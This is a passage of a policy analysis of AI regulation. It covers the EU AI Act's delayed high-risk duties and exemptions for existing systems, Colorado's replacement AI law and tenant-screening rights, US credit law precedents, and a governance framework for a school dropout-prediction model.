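The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested starting them some months after standards or other guidance became available, or on a final date if none did. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets.

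| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Accounts differ on when the EU adopted this regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026. The text in the Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. It was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

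The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. This is a fair reason to postpone a duty such as accuracy, since a small developer can hardly be confident of meeting a requirement that experts have not managed to specify. Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

But legislators postponed the high-risk duties as a block, including some that need no standard. The bank could tell applicants today that software helps decide on their loans. It could also keep logs, so that regulators could see how such scores work in practice while the standards committee finishes its work. The standards may still not be ready by the new dates. Under the regulation, the Commission should have supporting measures in place in time, and if it doesn't, legislators will face the same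 choice in 2027.

### Systems already in use

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The original Act set the cut-off for existing systems at 2 August 2026. The amendment ties the cut-off to the date the duties begin, so delaying the duties also exempts more systems.

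| System and date of first sale or use | Original Act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Loan score, March 2026 | Exempt until its design changes significantly | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Loan score, March 2027 | Covered | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Loan score, March 2028 | Covered | Covered |
| AI medical device, March 2028 | Covered | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
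| City's welfare model, March 2027 | Covered | Must comply by August 2030 |

Read naturally, the new text moves the cut-off date for medical devices and other regulated products by two years, but moves the date when the duties for those products apply by only one.

The preamble to the amendment widens the exemption further. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its loan score to one bank in November 2027 could sell the same product to fifty more in 2030, while a competitor that launches a better score in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement.

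This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid changing the product. The Act doesn't make clear whether retraining counts as a significant change. Its preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", but the Act defines that partly by what the developer planned in its first conformity assessment, which an exempt system never had.

Many hospitals kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after a better one came out, and lenders and employers could easily do the same with loan scores and hiring tools.

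There is a reasonable case for some exemption, since a developer may no longer have the training records that the technical file requires. Missing records support giving existing systems more time, as the Act does for those used by public authorities, but are a poor argument for exempting private systems indefinitely. Exempt systems are still subject to the Act's bans, to discrimination law, and to data protection law, which gives people some rights over automated decisions.

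### Too much regulation or too little

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real". The amendment does leave the requirements almost intact, and if they are excessive, delaying them doesn't fix that. But the delay makes a real difference to a company that launches its product in time to escape them.

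The cost of complying with the Act is uncertain. The impact assessment for the Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of at most about 8.5% of the price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned the same year that compliance could cost a small business up to €400,000.

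Both figures go back to the same study for the Commission. The main difference between them is quality management. The study put the cost of building a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to run it. A maker of medical devices already has one, but the loan company may not. Even at the lower figure, set-up would cost the company about €3,900 per customer if it sold to fifty banks, and more than the price of the product if it sold to only one. The study predates both the final Act and the standard on quality management, so nobody yet knows the real cost.

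Penalties for small companies could also be lower than the cost of complying. The maximum fine for breaking most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small company. If the loan company's turnover is €4 million, the maximum fine would be €120,000, although regulators can also take the product off the market. The amendment offers a more sensible remedy by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that the original Act reserved for the very smallest.

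Civil society groups make the opposite complaint, that the EU is weakening protections before anyone has tried them. More than a hundred organisations opposed the Commission's plans for digital law in November 2025. Besides the delay, they can point to the weaker duty to train staff. The original Act required developers and deployers to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they only have to support the development of that knowledge. The EU also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

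The EU says the amendment does not reduce protection, and parts of it add some. It bans software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It also clarifies that bodies enforcing equality law can obtain a developer's documents through the market regulator, which could help an applicant who suspects that a loan score discriminates. But if the score went on sale before December 2027 and its design has not changed, the Act never required its developer to write those documents.

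## Colorado's replaced AI law and the example of credit law

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, while Colorado repealed its own before they took effect. The state's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by their software. Its replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly gives people rights after an unfavourable decision. American lenders have worked under similar rules since the 1970s, so the United States has long experience of what such rights can achieve.

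### A duty to prevent discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a landlord who meant no harm could still have had to answer for using a tenant score to reject far more Black applicants than white ones.

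Reasonable care comes from accident law, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done. Under the 2024 law, courts would presume that a deployer had taken such care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed each system's impact every year and gave the required notices. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its data, any known risk of discrimination and what the deployer had done about it. A deployer that found discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments.

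Polis signed the bill but wrote to legislators that he worried about a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the bill regulated results regardless of intent, whereas anti-discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct. The second objection is overstated, since US employment law has recognised claims based on results since 1971. But the attorney general would have had to decide how large a gap in results between groups showed a lack of care, and a small letting agency could not have known the answer in advance.

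### Repeal before use

The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and at a special session that August they moved the date to 30 June 2026. Companies complained of vague terms and high costs, and talks broke down largely over how developers and deployers should share liability. Consumer groups wanted to keep the duty of care because a rejected renter sees only one refusal and cannot detect a pattern. They thought the company with the data should look for one.

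The governor's working group then drafted a replacement. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, describes it as a shift from prescribing how companies govern their systems to making them disclose what they do. Pressure grew when Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the 2024 law and the US Department of Justice intervened (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

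Colorado gave up two years of preparation without learning whether the 2024 law would have prevented discrimination, as one side predicted, or mainly created work for consultants, as the other did. Legislators could have started by requiring only the impact assessments and reviewed the results.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the lawsuit was continuing despite the repeal and that enforcement was still suspended. But the April order concerned the 2024 law, and the attorney general has continued preparing for the new one to start in January. A federal proposal in July against state AI laws singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

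### One refused tenant

The Colorado General Assembly replaced the state's AI law with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies when software uses personal data to produce an output, such as a score, that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

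Suppose a letting agency rents a screening tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the agency accepts people who score at least 60. A woman applies for a flat.

1. Before using the score, the agency has to tell her that it uses such a tool. A prominent link beside the application form is enough.
2. She scores 52 and the agency turns her down. Within 30 days it must send her a plain description of the decision and the score's part in it. It must also explain her rights and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data behind the score.
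3. She asks for her data and finds an eviction case against somebody with the same name. She can have this corrected. The attorney general's first draft rules would then make the agency repeat the decision with the right data. If her new score is 66, she passes.
4. If the data were right all along, she has no right to have the 52 changed, because the Act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. She can still ask for a human review, but the agency has to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

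The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider evidence such as references, and may not default to the score. This is more demanding than the oversight in earlier cases, which did little to correct the scores of patients or welfare applicants. It still depends on the reviewer being willing to disagree with a score their employer pays for.

The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and works through a similar case. A management company declines to renew a lease because its software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant finds that the record lists rule violations but omits that investigators cleared him of some of them. Running the software again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that fact, so the reviewer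 has to look at the tenant's evidence. If the records were accurate and complete but the prediction was still bad, the reviewer would have to check the software itself. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, and it treats the loss of the lease as such a harm. It is less clear whether losing one flat out of several on the market would count.

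Time is a bigger problem for the applicant. The agency can take 30 days to explain the refusal and, under the draft, another 45 to answer her request. Even if she writes back the same day, she may wait 75 days for an answer, and someone else may have moved into the flat after two weeks. The draft tells deployers to put the refusal on hold "where possible", but few landlords with an empty flat are likely to decide that they can wait.

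Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed and the offender has not broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

The Act leaves discrimination to existing law. Developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination statutes, and courts divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. These rules settle for Colorado some of the questions Derek Mobley is still litigating against Workday, and they address the dispute that caused the 2025 talks to fail. But the renter would have to prove her case without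 the 2024 law's yearly assessments, which might have recorded how often the tool rejected people like her.

### How much influence is material

Many tools advise a person who then decides, so whether the law covers them depends largely on how the rules define material influence. An employer can avoid New York's bias-audit law by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview. Colorado's threshold is lower, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two ways of applying it. Both presume that a score influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the score beforehand and the decision matched it, but they differ on how the deployer can rebut the presumption.

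| What the agency's manager does | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the 52 and refuses the applicant | Covered | Covered |
| Sees the 52, rings two former landlords and refuses because of what they say | Probably covered, since the score was not trivial | Probably not covered, if the calls mattered much more |
| Writes down a refusal after the calls, then opens the score | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

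The department chose the second option in a revised draft on 6 October, according to Crenshaw (2026), who wrote to the department for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw welcomed the choice but wanted the presumption narrowed. A well-trained manager will often agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons, and Crenshaw argues that the presumption then treats agreement as influence. That is true, but a manager can rebut the presumption with a dated note of the phone calls. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking. Similarly, no one could check the sentencing judge's claim that the COMPAS score had made no difference to Eric Loomis's sentence.

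Businesses had other complaints, which they also raised at a public hearing on 26 October. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, says Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine operations. The Chamber opposes making deployers reveal an applicant's score, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. It also wants deployers to name only categories of data source, such as public records, rather than each broker or court. Naming only categories would badly weaken the right to correction. The woman with the wrong eviction record needs to know which company supplied it, or the same error may reappear at the next agency.

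The objection about time is stronger. The rules must be final by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, and the Chamber asked for at least a year to comply after publication. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which does not bind him or his successor. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups made the same request at the hearing and said the rules might conflict with existing laws.

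Consumer advocates said at the same hearing that the draft was too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy group, said many of the rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Her complaint has some force against the second option, which rewards a deployer for having a person look at other information, because that person may rely on the score more than they admit.

### California's rules

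California's rules for automated decisions, which are part of the state's privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with over about $28 million in revenue, or with data on 100,000 people or households, or that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
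| Which tools | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that decide without human involvement |
| Notice before use | A general notice | A detailed notice of how the tool works and what happens to people who opt out |
| Correcting data | Part of the rights after a refusal | A separate right elsewhere in the privacy law |
| Avoiding the tool's decision | Human review after a refusal, if commercially reasonable | A right to opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards, with exceptions |

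The two states give human reviewers almost opposite roles. Colorado offers a human review to people a tool has helped to reject. In California, a company that has a qualified reviewer from the start is exempt from the rules. To qualify, the reviewer must know how to interpret the score, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the power to change the decision. If the letting agency's manager meets that test, a refused tenant in California gets no notice about the tool and no appeal under these rules. If the tool decides alone, she has more protection than she would in Colorado, because she can often opt out before it is used.

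### The credit laws of the 1970s

Much of Colorado's new Act is familiar to lenders, and it lets a creditor combine its notice with the one federal law already requires. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when credit bureaus kept files that people could not see, some containing neighbours' gossip. The statute required bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", let people dispute what the files contained, and made lenders name the bureau whose report had led to a refusal. It did not define who deserved a loan. A bureau now generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must delete what it cannot verify. The law also covers companies that sell tenant screening reports.

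The Equal Credit Opportunity Act followed in 1974. It banned discrimination by sex and marital status at a time when many banks would not lend to a married woman without her husband's signature. An amendment in 1976 added race, religion, national origin and age, and gave applicants who were refused credit the right to specific reasons.

People disagreed then about whether statistical scoring was fair at all, and particularly about the use of age, which helps predict repayment but can't be changed. Congress compromised by letting lenders count age in a scoring system only if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound", and by barring them from counting being elderly against an applicant. To show that a system is sound, the regulation requires the developer to compare good and bad borrowers, use accepted statistical methods and recheck the score periodically. People who distrusted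 scores and those who sold them could both accept that a score should at least predict what its seller claimed.

Giving reasons for a score takes some arithmetic. The official commentary on the regulation accepts a method that compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who barely passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
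| Payment history | 30 | 52 | 22 |
| Debt compared with income | 28 | 40 | 12 |
| Years in current job | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 16 | None |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 30 |

The lender would tell this applicant that the main reasons were missed payments and too much debt. It may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards. Colorado's draft has a nearly identical prohibition.

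The method works because the score is a sum of points. In many newer models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide a low score among its causes. Two reasonable methods can give the same applicant different reasons. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons has broken the Act, which may push companies towards simpler models.

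### What the credit laws achieved and missed

The best evidence on the accuracy of credit reports comes from a study in the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus and dispute what looked wrong.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their credit | 26% |
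| Got at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category for a loan | 5% |

More than forty years after Congress demanded maximum possible accuracy, about one person in twenty was in a worse risk category than they should have been. That would be 10 million of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files. About four in five participants who filed disputes got some change to their reports. The right to correction worked reasonably well for people who used it, but researchers guided them, and most borrowers don't check their reports until a lender refuses them. The study is old, but in 2021 Consumer Reports found errors in the reports of 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers, though people who suspected a mistake may have been more likely to volunteer.

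Disputes often fail because the bureau typically asks the lender that supplied an item to confirm it, and the lender checks the item against the same records that contained the error. Colorado's first draft is stricter on this point, since the applicant's word is enough if the deployer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it.

Unlike Colorado's Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people sue, for $100 to $1,000 each if the violation was wilful. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, people sued under it because a credit bureau had flagged them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers after comparing only their first and last names with a government list. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case could sue over this error because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same error in their files but could not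 sue over it because they could not show concrete harm.

The credit laws did much less about unequal results. A separate statute, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications, and since 1990 the reports have included applicants' race. In 2022 lenders refused about 16% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and about 7% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Differences in income, debt and credit history explain part of this gap. People still disagree about the rest, but they can argue from published figures that include successful applications. Colorado's Act requires no similar reports. Its notices will go to individual refused renters and won't show how often a tool refuses each group.

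Notices and corrections also can't help someone whose data are accurate but whose score measures the wrong thing. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter with a housing voucher and a good record of paying rent, lost a flat because of a score from the company SafeRent. She and other renters argued that the score relied on credit history and left out the voucher, which guaranteed much of the rent. They also argued that this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million in 2024. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for a time unless an outside group validated the score.

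That case rested on disparate impact, the doctrine Mobley mainly relies on against Workday. The doctrine's status now differs between renting and lending. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and a federal agency can't overrule that. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention such claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows them. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing its regulation to say that the Act does not allow them. Under that rule, a lender whose model refused Black applicants far more often than others would break the Act only if it had treated them differently on purpose, although state law might still apply.

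### Testing by banks

Bank supervisors added safeguards that neither credit law contained. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. Under the guidance, a bank should keep a list of its models, including those it buys, and have people who did not build a model test it. These testers check whether the design makes sense, monitor the model's performance in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also need enough standing in the bank to make managers listen.

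The guidance required no agreement on fair lending, because a bank, whatever its views on equality, wants to know whether its loan score works. The guidance is harder to evaluate than the credit laws because examiners' findings about a bank are confidential. It also puts protecting the bank first. A model that wrongly rejects good borrowers loses the bank some business but causes no defaults, so the bank's testers may not look very hard for such errors.

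A newer letter, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI (models that write text or carry out tasks by themselves) from model risk management, according to Monitaur. Monitaur sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. An ordinary loan score is neither kind of AI, but if a bank used a large language model to assess loan applications, the guidance might not cover it.

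Colorado's new Act requires notices and corrections like those in credit law, but not the kind of testing that banks do. A developer must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations, so it has little reason to look for unknown ones. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether developers should at least have to disclose that they have not tested their tools.

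## What a governance framework for a narrow system needs

Credit law entitles people to notices and corrections, bank supervisors ask for independent testing, and the FDA lets medical developers set pass marks in advance. A deployer could combine these safeguards for one system without waiting for legislation. Suppose a large American school district buys a model that predicts which pupils will drop out.

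Each autumn the model scores the district's 10,000 eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14. Without extra help, 1,000 of them would fail to finish high school on time. The model flags 1,000 pupils, and 400 of those would fail to finish on time without help. The district's support programme has 500 places, at $2,000 each.

| | Would drop out | Would graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 8,400 |

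A flagged pupil is four times as likely to drop out as the average pupil, but the model misses 60% of future dropouts. It also flags twice as many pupils as the district has places for.

A framework for this model needs nine parts. Each lets people go on disagreeing about some things and makes somebody decide others.

| Part | Can leave open | Someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Aims, ethics, safety | Best practice: which tools need an entry |
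| Stated purpose and proxy | Ethics, safety | Aims: whom the programme is for |
| Comparison with a simpler rule | Ethics, safety | Best practice: which rule the model has to beat, and by how much |
| Local validation | Aims | Safety: how many errors are too many. Ethics: which groups to compare |
| Named owner | Aims, ethics, safety | Best practice: who may switch the model off |
| Monitoring limits | Aims | Safety: how bad the figures may get before someone acts |
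| Incident reports | Aims, ethics | Safety: which events are serious enough to report |
| Appeal | Aims, safety | Ethics: whose objection can change the outcome |
| Conditions for retirement | Ethics | Aims and safety: which results count as failure |

Once the district has written down a purpose, the later parts mostly don't reopen the argument about aims.

### Registers and vendors' own accounts

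The register entry would list the model's purpose, developer, owner, data sources and the date of its last test. Parents can agree that they should be able to find out the model exists, even if they disagree about whether it should be used.

New York City has published an inventory of its agencies' algorithmic tools every year under Local Law 35. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report* covers each tool's use and purpose, its datasets and the vendor's involvement. The 2025 edition, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists more tools, from more agencies, than any earlier edition.

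New York City's agencies report their own tools, and a state audit in August 2026 found the inventory incomplete. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the public had no formal way to complain. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit and had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. City law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. City Hall has budgeted six posts for it but announced little else.

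The record number of entries could mean that agencies use more tools or report more of them. Nobody can tell which without an independent count. New York State has similar trouble with its inventory, and News From The States reports that auditors had predicted the gaps because agency staff had no training in recognising AI.

The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, is no more complete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government bodies and found about 5% of them in the register. Entries can also mislead, as Amsterdam's out-of-date entry for Smart Check shows. The school district could improve on both registers by having its finance office refuse to pay for any scoring tool without a current entry. That would cover every scoring tool the district buys, but not a spreadsheet that an analyst builds at one school.

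Most of what goes into an entry comes from the vendor. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Agencies wanted to use the sheets to check risks, while vendors often saw them as marketing or a formality. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that buyers need.

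Vendors have understandable reasons to say little on a public sheet, since competitors and lawyers can read it too. The coalition mainly checks that a sheet is complete, so a vague answer passes. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. The district should treat the answers as claims to test, and its contract should give it the right to test them on its own records.

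### The proxy and the simpler rule

The district's purpose might be "to help pupils finish school who otherwise would not". But the model predicts whether a pupil will graduate within four years of starting high school, so a pupil who takes five years counts as a failure. A more serious problem is that the pupils most likely to drop out may not be the ones whom tutoring helps most, so the district has to say which group it wants to tutor.

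Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, and schools received lists of pupils marked green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils and found that the system ranked them well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group.

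They then tested whether the label helped pupils. The state called pupils high-risk if their score, with a small allowance for error, fell below 0.785. Pupils just either side of that line are nearly identical, so a jump in graduation there is probably due to the label. The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6. The study therefore can't rule out either a worthwhile gain or no gain, and it covers only pupils near the line.

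An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools lasted one year, too short to measure graduation. It found a small fall in chronic absence, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports fewer failed courses as well.

One possible reason for the weak result in Wisconsin is that warning a school about a pupil doesn't ensure that the pupil gets extra help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the pupils on the lists. After a decade, the state had good records of its predictions but hardly any of the help that was supposed to follow.

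Perdomo and colleagues also built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Among the 11% of pupils it ranked most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. They argue that targeting support with either model would produce the same number of extra graduates if support added five percentage points to the chances of anyone not already nearly certain to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach is "much more actionable". A state can also use it to pay for things no single pupil can receive, such as smaller classes.

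The argument depends on support working equally well for both groups, which nobody has shown. School-level targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. This targeting works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are highly segregated by income, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of New York City.

The district should at least compare its model with a rule that staff could apply by hand. Suppose that flagging the 1,000 pupils with the worst attendance and grades finds 360 future dropouts, and that the model costs $150,000 a year more than the rule. If the district fills its places at random from the flagged pupils:

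- with the model, 500 places reach 500 × 0.40 = 200 future dropouts
- with the rule, the district can afford 75 more places, and 575 × 0.36 = 207.

The less accurate method reaches more of the right pupils. The model is the better buy only if it adds less than about $111,000 a year to the cost of the rule.

### Validation, monitoring and a lottery

To validate the model locally, the district runs it on its own eighth-graders from six years ago, whose results it already knows. With 1,000 flags, the district can estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. For a group with only 50 flags, the margin is about 14 points, so the test can miss a large difference between small groups.

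Wisconsin should have looked harder at such differences. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils scored around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A lower score meant higher priority, so a school working down the list would have reached the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

Monitoring is harder because this autumn's pupils won't finish school for nearly five years. The district needs earlier signs of trouble, with limits it sets before seeing the figures:

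| Measure | Limit | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with no attendance record | Over 5% | Withhold the list until staff repair the data |
| Pupils the model flags | Under 800 or over 1,200 | Find out within two weeks what changed |
| Flagged pupils without a place who fail a ninth-grade course | Under 30% | Go back to the simpler rule and revalidate the model |

These numbers are invented, and people could reasonably choose others. If the vendor retrains the model every year, the district can also require each version to meet fixed pass marks, as in an FDA change control plan.

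Pupils who avoid the predicted outcome because the programme helped them will count as false alarms, like the hospital patients whom the nurses' calls helped. This will distort the final results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem with graduation warnings.

Because there are only 500 places for the 1,000 flagged pupils, the district can assign them by lottery and compare the two groups' dropout rates to estimate the effect of a place. If 30% of pupils with a place drop out and 40% of those without one do, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. One year of data would be too little to establish a difference of 5 points, but three years would probably be enough.

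The district has to turn away half the flagged pupils with or without a lottery, and it doesn't yet know whether those with the highest scores gain the most. Some parents will still object that a lottery can pass over a pupil at very high risk.

### Who checks the flags

Many frameworks rely on a person to review what the software recommends. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that staff be able to overrule it, and some require the review to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works.

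People often accept wrong advice from software, and when they overrule the software, they tend to make the decision worse. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. Explaining a recommendation can make people more likely to trust it when it is wrong. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

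Later experiments mostly support Green's view, though people sometimes trust the software too little. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did not reliably become more accurate, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, particularly when making decisions. Adding AI helped when people were already better than the AI at the task.

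So the district should find out whether its counsellors have information the model lacks. Green cites experiments in which people did better if they made a first judgment before seeing the software's output. Each September, before the flags arrive, the counsellors could list the pupils they worry about. If the pupils named only by the counsellors often drop out, the district has a good reason to let the counsellors fill some of the places.

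Relying on human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, and the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Counsellors shouldn't have to answer for following a bad list, so the owner named in the register should be someone senior with the power to switch the model off, such as the deputy superintendent.

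The owner would also receive the incident reports, which might describe a fault that erased a school's attendance records or a teacher who used a flag to keep a pupil out of an advanced class. Each report should include the number of pupils on the list so that readers can calculate rates. Readers can't calculate rates from American crash reports without mileage.

An appeal is simple for a flagged pupil, whose family can see the flag, correct a wrong record, as borrowers can under credit law, and refuse the place. The 600 future dropouts the model misses have no flag to contest, so they need another route, such as letting any parent or teacher ask for a place. If 3% of families asked for a two-hour review, staff would spend 600 hours a year on these reviews, about a third of one person's job.

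### NIST, ISO and the limits of procedure

The district doesn't have to invent all this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** assign responsibilities, keep an inventory and plan how to retire systems.
- **Map:** write down the purpose, the setting and the people affected.
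- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with, respond to incidents and be able to switch the system off.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, addresses similar issues by setting out requirements for a management system. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, and has its managers review the results and correct faults. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, whereas NIST's framework has no certification.

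The usual objection is that both check procedures rather than results. NIST's framework expressly lets its users decide how much risk is acceptable. A certified district could test its programme properly, find that it helps nobody, record this as an accepted risk and probably keep its certificate. A parent who sees the certificate might easily take it as proof that the predictor works.

That is a good reason not to advertise the certificate, but the procedures are still worth following. If a district never measures, it has no results for anyone to criticise, and people can agree to measure before they agree on what results are good enough.

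*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes to close part of the gap by having auditors check a system against public criteria, reach a clear verdict such as pass or fail, and publish at least part of the result. Lam and colleagues work for an audit firm, so they would gain from demand for such audits. One criterion could be that at least 35% of flags were correct in the latest local test. An auditor can verify that, but the school board would still have to choose the 35% threshold.

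### Uses to presume illegitimate

Everything so far assumes that the district may use the model if it takes enough care. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would start from the opposite presumption. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. They find seven recurring flaws:

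1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target differs from what people care about.
3. The training data don't match the people the system meets.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
5. Technical repairs can't remove unfair differences between groups.
6. Proper appeals use up the promised savings.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the score.

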